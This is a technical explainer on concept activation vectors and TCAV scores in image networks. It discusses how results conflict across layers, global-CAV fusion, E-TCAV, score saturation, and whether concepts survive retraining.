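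Ordinary layers break the condition because they contain functions such as the rectifier, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If a neuron's input is 2 for one picture and −3 for another, adding 1 to both raises the first output from 2 to 3 but leaves the second at zero. The later vector would have to be 1 for the first picture and 0 for the second. A single value works for both only if the neuron's input stays on the same side of zero for every picture, before and after the addition. The sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function common in older networks, never allows a consistent pair of vectors. Adding 1 raises its output by 0.23 from an input of 0, but by only 0.03 from an input of 3.

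### How large is the mismatch?

Real networks might still come close to consistency. Nicolson and colleagues measured how close with the consistency error,

$$\|f(a + v_1) - (f(a) + v_2)\|$$

which is the distance between the two later activations that the two pushes produce. They scaled each push to about 1% of the average length of the activations at its layer, so that the results would still resemble activations the network normally has. The earlier vector was always an ordinary CAV, for example for "striped" in a ResNet-50. For the later vector they tried several candidates:

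- an ordinary CAV for the same concept, fitted at the later layer with different random pictures
- an optimised vector, which they adjusted by gradient descent until the error stopped falling
- a projected vector, $f(v_1)$, which they obtained by running the earlier CAV through the layers as if it were an activation
- random vectors, including CAVs fitted to two sets of random pictures.

The ordinary CAV had a smaller error than the random vectors, so the two layers' vectors correspond to some degree. The optimised vector's error was smaller still, but above zero. Optimisation from different starting points ended at nearly the same error, which suggests that no vector could do much better. The projected vector's error was also above zero, as expected for layers that don't preserve addition.

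Mismatched lengths explain little of this. When the researchers varied the size of the later push between 0 and 2% of the average activation, the lowest error was only a little below the original. Smaller pushes wouldn't remove the mismatch either, because a rectifier passes on all of a tiny push for one picture and none of it for another.

### Scores that contradict each other

The network with the contradictory "cross" scores was trained on Elements, a synthetic dataset that Nicolson and colleagues built for such tests. Each image contains four objects that vary in colour, shape and texture, and the classes are combinations such as "solid red squares". The network was almost perfectly accurate, and the linear classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate at each layer the researchers used. But for "solid red squares", the TCAV score for "cross" was above the random baseline at one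 layer and below it at the next.

In the ResNet-50, classifiers for "striped" were more than 96% accurate at all the layers tested. Results from the earlier layers suggested that "tiger" and "leopard" were not sensitive to stripes, while results from the second-to-last block suggested that stripes counted towards both. In the skin-lesion network, the concept "ruler" counted towards melanoma at one layer and against it at a later one. The two classifiers' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer either layer.

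To find out how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues defined a layer consistency score. Let $q$ be the share of layers at which a concept's TCAV score for a class lies above the random baseline. Then

$$S = |2q - 1|$$

With eight layers, the score is 1 if all eight are on the same side of the baseline, 0.75 if one is on the other side, 0.5 if two are, and 0 if they split evenly.

| | Elements | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
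|---|---|---|
| Pairs of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Mean score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Score at or below 0.5 | 158 (23%) | 13 (14%) |
| Score of exactly 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

A mean of 0.868 implies that, for the average pair, about 93% of the layers were on the majority side. If coin tosses decided the side for each of eight layers, the mean would be about 0.27. So layers usually agree, but an analyst who tests a handful of concepts should expect to find a conflict.

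The score depends only on which side of the baseline each layer falls. With a baseline of 0.5, layers scoring 0.49 and 0.51 count as disagreeing, while layers scoring 0.51 and 1 count as agreeing. Some of the disagreements may therefore be small. However, Nicolson and colleagues concentrated on later layers and on concepts that the classifiers recognized well, and agreement may be lower elsewhere in a network.

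### Which layers give repeatable vectors?

Some layers also give steadier vectors than others. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, measured this in three image classifiers and three object detectors, which are networks that find and label the objects in a picture. They fitted each CAV 15 times at the same layer and multiplied two averages:

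$$\text{stability} = \text{mean F1} \times \text{mean cosine similarity}$$

The cosine is the average over all pairs of runs. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a concept's pictures that the classifier finds with the share of the pictures it picks out that actually show the concept. The product of the cosine and F1 is high only if the vector's direction is similar across runs and the classifier identifies the concept accurately.

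The concepts for the classifiers were "stripes", "zigzags" and "dots". For the detectors, the researchers pasted image patches of legs, heads and torsos onto random noise. They fitted some CAVs to the full grid of activations, as Kim and colleagues had done, and others to activations averaged over all positions, which leaves one number per channel.

| Network | Averaged positions: best layer | Full grid: first layer tested | Full grid: best layer |
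|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.900 (5th of 7) | 0.520 | 0.689 (4th) |
| SqueezeNet | 0.876 (7th of 7) | 0.479 | 0.752 (6th) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.885 (6th of 7) | 0.291 | 0.816 (6th) |
| YOLOv5s (detector) | 0.915 (6th of 10) | 0.199 | 0.626 (8th) |
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 0.882 (9th of 10) | 0.145 | 0.647 (10th) |
| SSD (detector) | 0.909 (6th of 10) | 0.136 | 0.712 (10th) |

The best layer was always in the middle or later part of the network, but its position differed between networks and sometimes between the two kinds of CAV in one network, so no single depth is best in every case.

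The product also obscures a trade-off between how repeatable the vectors are and how well they recognize their concepts. In ResNet-50 with averaged positions, the cosine between runs fell from 0.97 at the first layer tested to 0.87 at the last, while F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.96. Choosing a layer by cosine alone would therefore have selected the first one tested, where the vectors were worst at recognizing their concepts.

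More concept pictures made the vectors more stable. Mikriukov and colleagues compared 20, 40, 60 and 80 training examples per concept and recommend at least 40 to 60, since 80 usually added little. Their cosines may be somewhat inflated because, if all runs drew on the same 100 examples, any two runs shared at least 60 of their 80 training examples. The classifiers also only had to distinguish each concept from the other two, which may be easier than distinguishing it from everything else a picture can contain.

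A sensitivity score also depends on gradients, which were less stable in early layers. Mikriukov and colleagues recomputed the sensitivities with a gradient averaged over 50 slightly noisy copies of each picture. In ResNet-50, this changed the sign of 146 out of 1,500 sensitivities for full-grid CAVs at the first layer tested and none at the last. Early and late layers can therefore give somewhat different scores for a reason unrelated to the concept.

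### Different concepts, or one concept measured differently?

Nicolson and colleagues speculate that CAVs from different layers represent different components of the same concept, which would make TCAV a different test at each layer. Their visualizations fit this idea. They started from random noise and altered the image to maximize the dot product between its activation and the CAV. For "car", earlier layers of the ResNet-50 produced box-like shapes, and later layers produced recognizable sections of cars. But neurons in earlier layers respond to smaller patches of a picture, so these images would probably look simpler at those layers even if the CAVs were equally good.

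The consistency errors are weaker evidence, because a network can fail the definition without changing the concept. Suppose one neuron responds to stripes, a rectifier follows it, and the tiger logit equals the rectifier's output. The CAV for "striped" points towards higher values both before and after the rectifier. Before the rectifier, the neuron's value is 2 for one picture of a tiger and −3 for another. A small step along the CAV there raises the logit for the first picture only, so the TCAV score is 0.5. After the rectifier, a small step raises the logit for both, so the score is 1. Both vectors represent the same neuron's response to stripes, but an analyst would see no consistent effect at the earlier layer and a uniform one at the later layer, much as Nicolson and colleagues did with stripes and tigers.

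Passing the test would prove little about meaning either. If the layers in between were linear, every earlier vector would have an exact partner, even a vector fitted to two sets of random pictures. A useful control would be to optimise a partner for such a meaningless vector and compare the remaining error with the error for "striped". If the two were equal, the error would reflect the network's non-linearity and not the concept. The random baselines of Nicolson and colleagues don't test this, because they keep the concept's CAV at the earlier layer and randomise only the CAV at the later layer.

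The estimator can also create a mismatch, even between linear layers. Difference of means always gives the consistent partner there, because a linear layer transforms the averages as it does any other activation, but a classifier may give a different vector. If the next layer only multiplies one neuron by ten, as in the earlier example of rescaled neurons, the classifier's vector is 79 degrees away from the consistent partner. Nicolson and colleagues used linear classifiers, so this may explain part of the gap between their ordinary and optimised vectors.

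The data at a single layer may also determine a classifier's direction only loosely. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, rotated a classifier's vector on two- and three-dimensional data and found that its loss stayed low over a considerable range of angles. Classifiers at two layers could have different directions within such a range and separate their examples about equally well.

In an example from Aslam and colleagues, the choice of estimator determined whether TCAV scores agreed across layers. For "necktie" and the class "not blond" in a DenseNet-121, support vector machines gave average scores of 0.94, 0.99, 0.52 and 0.45 at four successive layers, then 1.00 after the final pooling step. Difference of means gave 1.00 at all five. But for stripes in networks trained on ImageNet, support vector machines came closer to the pooling layer's scores than difference of means did at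 9 of the 15 layers tested.

A layer sometimes seems to affect all concepts alike. *GCAV* (2025), which presents a method for making results consistent across layers, reports that every concept tested at one layer of GoogLeNet scored high for "zebra". This is hard to explain by each concept having a different component at that layer.

A more direct test of whether two layers share a concept is whether they rank pictures alike. In *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) calculate the cosine similarity between a layer's CAV and the activation of each test picture, do the same at another layer, and correlate the two lists. This method works for layers of any size, but it is far more lenient than layer consistency. For example, four pictures with values of −3, −1, 2 and 4 before a rectifier have values of 0, 0, 2 and 4 after it. The two lists have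 a correlation of 0.95, although no consistent pair of vectors exists. This leniency is a drawback because a CAV for "car" and a CAV for "road" would also rank many photographs alike.

Agreement between layers doesn't guarantee that a concept's scores are trustworthy. In the skin-lesion study, the clinical scores were consistent across layers but untrustworthy. A flaw in the example pictures affects every layer, so testing more layers won't necessarily expose it.

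Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs at several layers, which reveals conflicts between layers but doesn't resolve them. Nicolson (2024) lists three open questions in the doctoral thesis *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*: why layers differ in their sensitivity, which layer's result to trust, and how to combine the sensitivities into one for the whole model. Even a combined sensitivity would describe how the output responds to a tiny change in activations along the CAV, while most users want to know how much the model relied on the concept.

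## Can one vector or one layer stand for the whole network?

An analyst who tests a concept at ten layers gets ten scores, and they can conflict. Nicolson and colleagues show such conflicts for ordinary ImageNet classes such as "car wheel", "dock" and "sidewalk". To get a single score, the analyst can average the scores, combine the layers' vectors into one, or use only the layer just before the output.

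The simplest option is to average the scores across layers. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) used TCAV to compare how strongly different ResNet-50 networks respond to dogs. It computed the score at every block and at the logit layer, dropped the layers where a t-test gave a p-value above 0.01, and averaged the rest. But scores of 0.9 and 0.1 average to 0.5, which looks the same as no effect at either layer. Dropping layers also exaggerates the effect. If two layers score 0.9 and six score 0.5, only the first two pass the test, so the reported score is 0.9, although the average of all eight is 0.6.

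### How the global CAV works

*GCAV* instead fuses a concept's vectors from all the layers into one, translates that vector back into each layer's space and computes an ordinary TCAV score there. Its three training stages run one after another.

The first stage brings the CAVs to a common length. Each layer gets its own autoencoder, a pair of small networks in which an encoder $E_l$ compresses a vector and a decoder $D_l$ tries to restore it. The encoder turns the layer's CAV $v_l$ into a code $z_l$ of 4,096 numbers (2,048 for ResNet-50, to save memory). Training minimizes

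$$L_{\text{rec}} = 1 - \cos(D_l(E_l(v_l)),\, v_l)$$

These autoencoders are very large for the amount of data. In the third stage of ResNet-50, a CAV has 200,704 entries and the encoder's first set of weights alone has about 411 million, but the researchers computed ten CAVs per concept at each layer. An autoencoder that large could memorize its training vectors, so restoring them well wouldn't show that the decoder can translate a new vector, such as the fused one.

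The codes now have equal length, but their coordinates still mean different things, because each autoencoder was free to choose its own. The second stage trains a further network to move codes for the same concept closer together. For two codes $z_a$ and $z_p$ of one concept from different layers, the loss is

$$L_{\text{align}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(z_a, z_p)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(z_a, z_p)/\tau} + \sum_n e^{\cos(z_a, z_n)/\tau}}$$

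where the codes $z_n$ come from CAVs fitted to two sets of random photographs, and the constant τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss falls as the two codes for "striped" become more similar to each other than to the random codes. A second term, with three times the weight, keeps each code close to where it started. This second term is also all that keeps different concepts apart, since the alignment loss pushes "striped" away from random vectors but not from "dotted".

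In the third stage, a network with self-attention (the mechanism that language models use to combine information from different words) mixes the aligned codes and averages them into a single code $z$. Each decoder turns this code into a vector for its own layer, and that vector gives a TCAV score $s_l$. With the default weights, the loss is

$$L_{\text{fuse}} = 3\,\text{Var}(s_1, \dots, s_L) + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[1 - \cos(D_l(z),\, D_l(\tilde z_l))\right]$$

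where $\tilde z_l$ is the layer's own aligned code. The variance term penalizes disagreement between layers, and the other term keeps each decoded vector close to the one for that layer alone. Because TCAV counts positive sensitivities, its score changes in jumps and has no useful slope, so the researchers substitute a smooth curve when they compute the gradients for training.

The scores in this loss are for a particular class, so fusion also uses pictures of that class and the network's gradients for it. A global CAV for "striped" that is trained to explain zebras is therefore partly fitted to zebras, whereas an ordinary CAV depends only on the probe dataset and serves equally well for zebras and tigers.

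### Results on three image networks

The researchers tested the method on nine or ten layers each of GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 V2 and MobileNetV2. They used 50 pictures per concept and ten random sets of 50. The standard deviation of the score across layers fell for all nine pairs of concept and class in all three networks. The table gives the mean score across layers for zebras, followed by the standard deviation.

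| Network | Concept | Separate CAVs | Global CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Striped | 0.783; 0.185 | 0.699; 0.042 |
| GoogLeNet | Zigzagged | 0.647; 0.232 | 0.503; 0.027 |
| GoogLeNet | Dotted | 0.463; 0.218 | 0.373; 0.019 |
| ResNet-50 | Striped | 0.593; 0.073 | 0.597; 0.050 |
| ResNet-50 | Zigzagged | 0.578; 0.051 | 0.597; 0.049 |
| ResNet-50 | Dotted | 0.470; 0.063 | 0.479; 0.046 |
| MobileNetV2 | Striped | 0.601; 0.145 | 0.600; 0.017 |
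| MobileNetV2 | Zigzagged | 0.618; 0.095 | 0.628; 0.031 |
| MobileNetV2 | Dotted | 0.484; 0.130 | 0.408; 0.021 |

The largest proportional drop was for "dotted" in GoogLeNet, from 0.218 to 0.019. ResNet-50's scores varied less to begin with, and the method reduced their spread less. The method also reduced the spread for three broader concepts with 500 pictures each. For "car" and the class "cab", for example, the spread fell from 0.176 to 0.098.

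*GCAV* also reports a range ratio, the gap between the highest and lowest scores divided by the highest score. The ratio can't exceed 1 when scores are between 0 and 1, but several of the printed values do, including one of 1.576. The standard deviations are therefore the safer measure.

A steadier score isn't necessarily more informative. In MobileNetV2, zigzags scored higher than stripes for zebras, and fusion kept that implausible order while making both scores look more certain. For the class "honeycomb" in the same network, "honeycombed" scored 0.572 and "stratified" 0.474 with separate CAVs. Global CAVs changed these scores to 0.511 and 0.508, removing nearly all of the difference between a concept that should matter and one that shouldn't.

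### What the variance penalty does

The evaluation measures the variance between layers, which training directly minimizes. A drop in this variance shows that the optimization worked, but it would also occur if the method forced unrelated vectors to agree.

The researchers' variations of the method suggest that the variance penalty accounts for most of the drop in standard deviation. For "striped" and "zebra" in GoogLeNet, the scores from separate CAVs had a standard deviation of 0.185. The global CAV reduced this to 0.042 with the default 3:1 ratio of the variance penalty to the closeness term, but only to 0.172 at 1:1. At 1:3 the standard deviation was 0.192, slightly worse than with separate CAVs. Without the fusion stage, which includes the penalty, it was 0.220, so alignment alone didn't make the scores more consistent, although it did help when fusion followed.

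When the researchers removed the closeness terms, the scores fell to about 0.5 at every layer. The layers then agreed almost perfectly, but the scores no longer contained any information about the concept.

The penalty can turn a vector just to make the layers' scores agree. In the two-neuron example from the first section, turning the CAV from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8) lowered the zebra score from 0.67 to 0.33. Suppose a second layer scores 0.33. If the first vector stays where it is, the scores have a variance of 0.028, which adds 0.083 to the loss at triple weight. Turning the vector removes the variance and adds only 0.02 for the lost closeness, because the two versions have a cosine of 0.96 and the loss averages over two layers. Training will therefore turn the vector, even though the first layer represents stripes exactly as before. At a ratio of 1:3, turning the vector would add 0.06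 to the loss and remove only 0.028, so the vector would stay where it was.

Some of the variance that the penalty removes may reflect real differences between layers. Kim and colleagues treated such differences as findings. In their networks, a concept for race had a stronger influence on "ping-pong ball" closer to the output, while stripes already influenced "zebra" in earlier layers. A TCAV score describes how the rest of the network responds to a small shift toward the concept at one layer, and that response need not be the same at every layer. If an analyst wanted to know where a network starts to use race, forcing the layers to agree would remove that information.

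The method also replaces the choice of layer with a choice of training settings. When the researchers varied the weights of the loss terms, the average score for "striped" ranged from 0.510, which means no effect, to 0.841, which means a strong one. An analyst has no obvious way to decide which setting is right.

The heatmaps in *GCAV* are more independent evidence, since the training losses don't use the concept's location in the picture. The map for "striped" spread into the sky and surroundings with separate CAVs, and was more concentrated on the zebra with the global CAV. Similar maps for "cobwebbed" and "honeycombed" also support the method, but these are only a few examples from GoogLeNet. A stronger test would apply the method to data like Pahde and colleagues' synthetic birds, where the true direction is known. A useful control would be to fuse CAVs fitted to random photographs. If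 those also gave consistent scores, consistency would not be evidence that the layers share a concept.

### One attack on one concept

The researchers also tried an attack from Brown and Kvinge. They altered the pixels of the "dotted" pictures to bring the pictures' activations at one late layer of GoogLeNet closer to those of striped pictures, then recomputed the scores for "zebra".

| | Attacked layer | Average over layers |
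|---|---|---|
| Separate CAVs | 0.52 → 0.96 | 0.46 → 0.75 |
| Global CAV | 0.38 → 0.49 | 0.37 → 0.53 |

The global CAV clearly moved less than the separate CAVs, but its average over all layers still rose by 0.16, more than the 0.11 at the attacked layer, and ended above 0.5. An analyst who had concluded that dots count against "zebra" would find no such effect after the attack. The researchers attribute the robustness to combining several layers, which dilutes a disturbance at any one of them. But the attack also raised the separate CAVs' average by 0.29, so it wasn't confined to one layer.

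The experiment covers only one concept, one class and one target layer, and its attack is designed against ordinary CAVs. An attacker who knew about the fusion could instead choose pixel changes that move the fused vector, and the experiment doesn't test how well that would work.

### E-TCAV: using the last layer only

E-TCAV, a method by Aslam and colleagues, avoids fusion by using scores from the penultimate layer, the last one before the final classifier, in place of scores from the few layers before it. In many image networks, the penultimate layer is the average pooling layer, and only a linear step separates it from the logits.

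If the logit is $h(a) = w \cdot a + b$, every picture has the same sensitivity, $w \cdot v$, so a single CAV $v$ scores 1 if $w \cdot v$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The score doesn't depend on the pictures of the class, so the analyst can replace all the gradient computations with one dot product. On CelebA, this cut the running time by 13–32%, depending on the network and the layer.

With a difference-of-means CAV, the result is simpler still. Write $\bar a_C$ and $\bar a_R$ for the average activations of the concept and reference pictures. Then

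$$w \cdot v = w \cdot (\bar a_C - \bar a_R) = (w \cdot \bar a_C + b) - (w \cdot \bar a_R + b)$$

The right-hand side is the average logit of the concept pictures minus the average logit of the reference pictures. So the score is 1 if striped pictures get a higher zebra logit on average than random pictures, and 0 if they don't. An analyst could find this out without computing a CAV or looking inside the network.

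That limits what the score can show about a concept. Aslam and colleagues checked the direction of their CAVs with "necktie" and the class "not blond", because 99.35% of the blond people in CelebA wear no necktie. As they expected, difference of means scored 1.000 at all 15 layers tested in three networks. But at the penultimate layer, this score means only that pictures of people with neckties get a higher "not blond" logit on average. Most of those people are men, and few men in CelebA are blond, so a CAV that represented "man" instead of "necktie" would pass the same test.

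### How closely do earlier layers agree?

E-TCAV is useful as a stand-in only if earlier layers give similar scores. To measure this, Aslam and colleagues choose a threshold and count two layers as agreeing on a concept if both scores lie above it or neither does. The layers disagree only when the threshold falls between their scores. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 therefore gives

$$\bar A(l, p) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \left(1 - |T_{c,l} - T_{c,p}|\right)$$

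where $T_{c,l}$ is the score of concept *c* at the earlier layer, $T_{c,p}$ is its score at the penultimate layer and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of concepts. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 give an agreement of 0.7. If the penultimate scores are all 0 or 1, an earlier layer that always scores 0.5 gets an agreement of exactly 0.5, though it contains no information. An agreement below 0.5 means that the two layers tend to give opposite answers.

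Aslam and colleagues tested 50 combinations of concept and class, covering 28 concepts. They applied three image networks to four datasets: CelebA, skin lesions, ImageNet, and SCDB, a synthetic set of large shapes that contain smaller ones. They also tested RoBERTa, a language model, on toxic and harmless Wikipedia comments. For each image network, the table gives the agreement at the nearest and furthest of the five earlier layers. Each cell lists the figure for difference of means, then the figure for support vector machines.

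| Network, layer | CelebA | Skin lesions | SCDB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, nearest | 1.00; 0.42 | 1.00; 0.71 | 0.96; 0.74 | 1.00; 0.94 |
| Inception-v3, furthest | 1.00; 0.95 | 0.72; 0.75 | 0.26; 0.31 | 0.67; 0.81 |
| ResNet-50, nearest | 1.00; 0.91 | 1.00; 0.76 | 0.96; 0.83 | 1.00; 0.95 |
| ResNet-50, furthest | 1.00; 1.00 | 0.89; 0.71 | 0.65; 0.60 | 0.24; 0.44 |
| DenseNet-121, nearest | 0.20; 0.52 | 0.90; 0.87 | 0.94; 0.63 | 0.98; 0.90 |
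| DenseNet-121, furthest | 1.00; 0.79 | 0.95; 0.85 | 0.88; 0.63 | 0.99; 0.89 |

Agreement was at least 0.75 in 45 of the 60 combinations of image network, layer and collection with difference of means, and in 35 with support vector machines. In RoBERTa, agreement was 1.000 at all five layers with difference of means and 0.44–0.70 with support vector machines. RoBERTa's classification head isn't linear, so Aslam and colleagues used a layer inside the head, after its last non-linear step, as the penultimate layer.

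Some of the perfect agreement is mathematically guaranteed. In Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, only average pooling and a linear classifier follow the nearest layer. Difference of means carries over exactly through linear steps, so with the same example pictures both layers must give the same score for any concept. The small shortfall on SCDB may come from different random samples. Only layers further back can show whether layers really agree, and the results there are mixed. Scores from ResNet-50's furthest layer mostly contradict those from the penultimate layer for stripes in ImageNet, and so do scores from Inception-v3's furthest layer on SCDB.

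In DenseNet-121, agreement with the penultimate layer doesn't follow the expected decline with distance. On CelebA, difference of means agreed with that layer perfectly at the furthest layer and hardly at all at the nearest. The network's design may explain this. Each of these layers adds 32 new channels to those from earlier layers, and the final classifier receives 1,024, so a CAV fitted only to the new channels would cover a small part of what determines the logit. DenseNet-121 also applies a rectifier before its final pooling, so even the nearest layer isn't linearly connected to the output.

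On ImageNet, scores from the penultimate layer and earlier layers often agreed better with support vector machines than with difference of means. Aslam and colleagues suspect that difference of means gives an inferior vector for such a complex task, and they recommend support vector machines there. They may be right, but the ImageNet results cover only one concept, stripes, and a few animal classes such as zebras and lions. Choosing the estimator by agreement is also circular, because two layers can give the same wrong score. The comparison shows which estimator makes the penultimate layer a better substitute for earlier ones, but not which estimator gives the right score.

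### Stable or saturated?

Difference of means often gave a score of 1.000 with a standard deviation of zero over 30 redraws. In RoBERTa, the average standard deviation was 0.000, compared with 0.162 for support vector machines. This apparently perfect stability may only reflect saturation, because the score can't go above 1.

At a layer with a linear path to the output, the average score is the share of CAVs for which $w \cdot v$ is positive. The spread adds no information because it can be calculated from that share.

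A spread of zero in the scores can hide considerable variation in the sensitivity, $w \cdot v$. Suppose that $w \cdot v$ varies between redraws with a standard deviation of half its mean. Each CAV then scores 1 with a probability of about 98%, and all 30 do so about half the time. In that case the analyst would report 1.000 ± 0.000. The score also doesn't reflect the size of the effect, because concept pictures that raise the average logit by 0.1 score the same as pictures that raise it by 4.

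Even a meaningless concept can look stable here. Suppose an analyst labels 200 random photographs as the concept and computes 30 CAVs by difference of means, each time contrasting the same photographs with a new random set of 200. By chance, the fixed photographs have a higher or lower average logit than the pool they came from, and this difference affects every comparison. If the average logits follow a normal distribution, the number of CAVs that score 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 30. All 30 therefore agree in 2 cases out of 31, or 6%, and a t-test at the 0.05 level gives a significant result in 20 out of 31, or 65%. Larger reference sets make this worse, because they reduce the variation between redraws but not the chance difference. Redrawing the concept photographs as well would expose the problem.

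Accounting for the size of each sensitivity doesn't help by itself. The Captum library's magnitude score divides the sum of the positive sensitivities by the sum of the absolute values of all sensitivities, so it also gives exactly 0 or 1 when every picture has the same sensitivity.

Schnoor and colleagues call the hard vote of a single CAV overconfident, and their calibrated score reduces the problem. At a linear layer, all pictures have the same gradient, so the class score becomes $\Phi(w \cdot v / \tau)$, where τ is the standard deviation of $w \cdot v$ over redraws. Sensitivities of 0.5 and 3 standard deviations above zero then score 0.69 and 0.999, whereas TCAV gives 1 for both. But the calibrated score still measures confidence in the sign, so to show whether the effect is large, the analyst has to report $w \cdot v$ itself with an error bar.

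### What each method keeps

| Method | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Separate score for each layer | Differences between layers | A single answer |
| Average over significant layers | Roughly how consistent the effect is where it exists | Which layers have the effect, and those that don't |
| Global CAV | A score for each layer, near a common value | Much of the difference between layers, and independence from the class |
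| E-TCAV | Whether the concept raises or lowers the logit from the last layer | Size of the effect, differences between pictures, and anything specific to earlier layers |

Which of these losses matters depends on the analyst's question. An analyst who wants to know whether striped pictures tend to get a higher zebra logit needs only the penultimate layer. For this question, the gap between the average logits is more informative than a score of 0 or 1, and it has a plain meaning that doesn't depend on a fusion network or its settings.

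Removing a shortcut at a middle layer, or finding where a network begins to use a concept, requires a vector from the layer being examined. A global CAV would be a reasonable choice only if its decoded vector matched the concept's local effect better than the layer's own CAV did. Lower variance between layers doesn't establish this.

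## Does a concept survive retraining, and how can directions from different models be compared?

So far, the network has stayed the same. Retraining it with a new seed produces a different network, often just as accurate. The angle between the old CAV and the new one doesn't show whether stripes still count towards "zebra" in the retrained network.

### Why raw angles mean nothing

In the two-neuron layer from the first section, the zebra logit was $3a_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}a_2^2$. If we swap the two neurons along with their connections, the logit becomes $3a_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}a_1^2$ and every picture still gets the same output. But a CAV that was (1, 0) becomes (0, 1), and the cosine between the two vectors is 0.

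A cosine of 1 would be no more informative. The CAV (0.6, 0.8) gave a TCAV score of 0.33 in the original network. The same coordinates give a score of 0.67 in the swapped network, because they correspond to (0.8, 0.6) in the original.

The neurons in a layer of 512 can be ordered in more than 10<sup>1,000</sup> ways, and training favours none of them. In a network with rectifiers, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten makes its activation ten times as large without changing the network's output.

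An analyst can compare sensitivity scores and TCAV scores across retrained networks without knowing which neurons correspond, because each score is a single number about the output. To do this, the analyst recomputes the CAV in each network from the same examples.

### Five networks trained to detect one heart rhythm

Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?* They trained a small convolutional network five times, changing only the training seed, to recognize atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in ten-second windows cut from 84 day-long recordings. The first network reached an AUC of 0.976 on patients it had not seen.

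Their three concepts were irregular spacing between heartbeats, the share of abnormal beats, and the distance in time to a change of rhythm. For each concept at each of three depths, they fitted 200 CAVs by logistic regression, each on a fresh draw of up to 300 windows with the concept and 300 without it. They compared the scores with those of CAVs fitted to randomly labelled windows.

Irregular timing is part of what defines atrial fibrillation, so a CAV for irregular timing could represent the diagnosis itself. To prevent this, the researchers rebuilt the CAVs using only windows without fibrillation. In the first network, one of the nine results then changed sign, another lost significance and a third became significant.

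They then repeated the controlled analysis on the four other networks. In the table, a plus means the concept's scores were significantly higher than the random ones, a minus means they were significantly lower, and a zero means there was no significant difference.

| Concept | Depth | First network | Other four networks | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | + | + + + + | Replicates |
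| Irregular timing | Middle | − | − + + 0 | Reversal |
| Irregular timing | Final | + | 0 + 0 + | Inconclusive |
| Abnormal beats | Early | + | + + + + | Replicates |
| Abnormal beats | Middle | − | − + + + | Reversal |
| Abnormal beats | Final | + | 0 + + + | Inconclusive |
| Distance to rhythm change | Early | + | − − − + | Reversal |
| Distance to rhythm change | Middle | 0 | − − − − | Replicates |
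| Distance to rhythm change | Final | − | 0 − + + | Reversal |

Three combinations replicated, four reversed and two were inconclusive. The criterion makes reversals easier to get than replications. A combination replicates only if its result is significant and has the same sign in all five networks, but it counts as reversed if even one retrained network gives a significant result with the opposite sign to the first network's. If each retrained network had a 10% chance of such a result, at least one of the four would produce it 34% of the time. Jennah and colleagues acknowledge the asymmetry and treat a reversal as a warning. All four reversals would still count if the criterion required significant opposite results from two networks, but only two would if it required three.

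One of the three replications doesn't meet the stated rule. The first network's result for the distance to a rhythm change at the middle depth wasn't significant, so the verdict should be "inconclusive" and the counts should be two, four and three.

The signs still agree more often than chance would predict. If a coin toss had decided the sign of each significant result, we would expect about one of the nine combinations to have no contradictions, but five had none. Irregular timing and abnormal beats both counted towards the diagnosis at the early depth in every network.

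The size of the disagreements is harder to judge because the comparison across networks gives only signs. With 200 redraws, even a small difference from the random scores can be significant, so some reversals could be between average scores as close as 0.52 and 0.48. The estimator could also cause some reversals, because a classifier's direction depends on the noise it learns to cancel, and that noise can differ in each retrained network. Repeating the analysis with difference of means would show how many reversals come from the networks rather than the estimator.

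Few other studies have recomputed labelled CAVs in fully retrained networks. The three networks that Schnoor and colleagues used to test α-TCAV shared their frozen lower layers. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) reports an average concept similarity of about 0.89 between two networks fine-tuned on bird photographs with different seeds, and about 0.80 between networks pretrained by different methods. But the two fine-tuned networks started from the same pretrained weights, so this is also a mild test. The most direct evidence therefore still comes from five small networks trained on one dataset. It shows that a concept's apparent effect can reverse after retraining, but not how often this happens.

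### Translating one network's activations into another's

To compare directions and not just scores, researchers fit an alignment map. They run the same inputs through both networks, giving pairs of activations $a_i$ and $a'_i$, and look for the linear function that best predicts one from the other:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\ \sum_i \|W a_i + b - a'_i\|^2$$

An orthogonal fit adds the condition $W^\top W = I$, which allows only rotations and reflections. It preserves lengths and angles, so it can undo a swap of two neurons but not the rescaling of one. A general linear map between two layers of 512 neurons has 262,144 free parameters, and an orthogonal map has just under half as many.

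A vector's correct translation depends on how the analyst computed it. Suppose that $a' = Wa + b$ holds exactly for every input, that $W$ is invertible, and that the two networks always give the same output. The offset $b$ cancels in a difference of means, so

$$v' = (W\bar a_C + b) - (W\bar a_R + b) = Wv$$

Gradients behave differently. Since $h'(Wa + b) = h(a)$, the chain rule gives $\nabla h = W^\top \nabla h'$. Writing $g$ for the first network's gradient and $W^{-\top}$ for the inverse of the transpose, we get $g' = W^{-\top} g$. The sensitivity in the second network is then

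$$g' \cdot v' = g^\top W^{-1} W v = g \cdot v$$

which is the same as in the first. Whatever the map, two networks that compute the same function agree on the sensitivity to a difference-of-means CAV.

They don't generally agree for a classifier CAV. The unpenalized least-squares classifier points along $u = \Sigma^{-1}v$. In the second network the covariance is $W\Sigma W^\top$, so the classifier becomes

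$$u' = (W\Sigma W^\top)^{-1} W v = W^{-\top}\Sigma^{-1} v = W^{-\top} u$$

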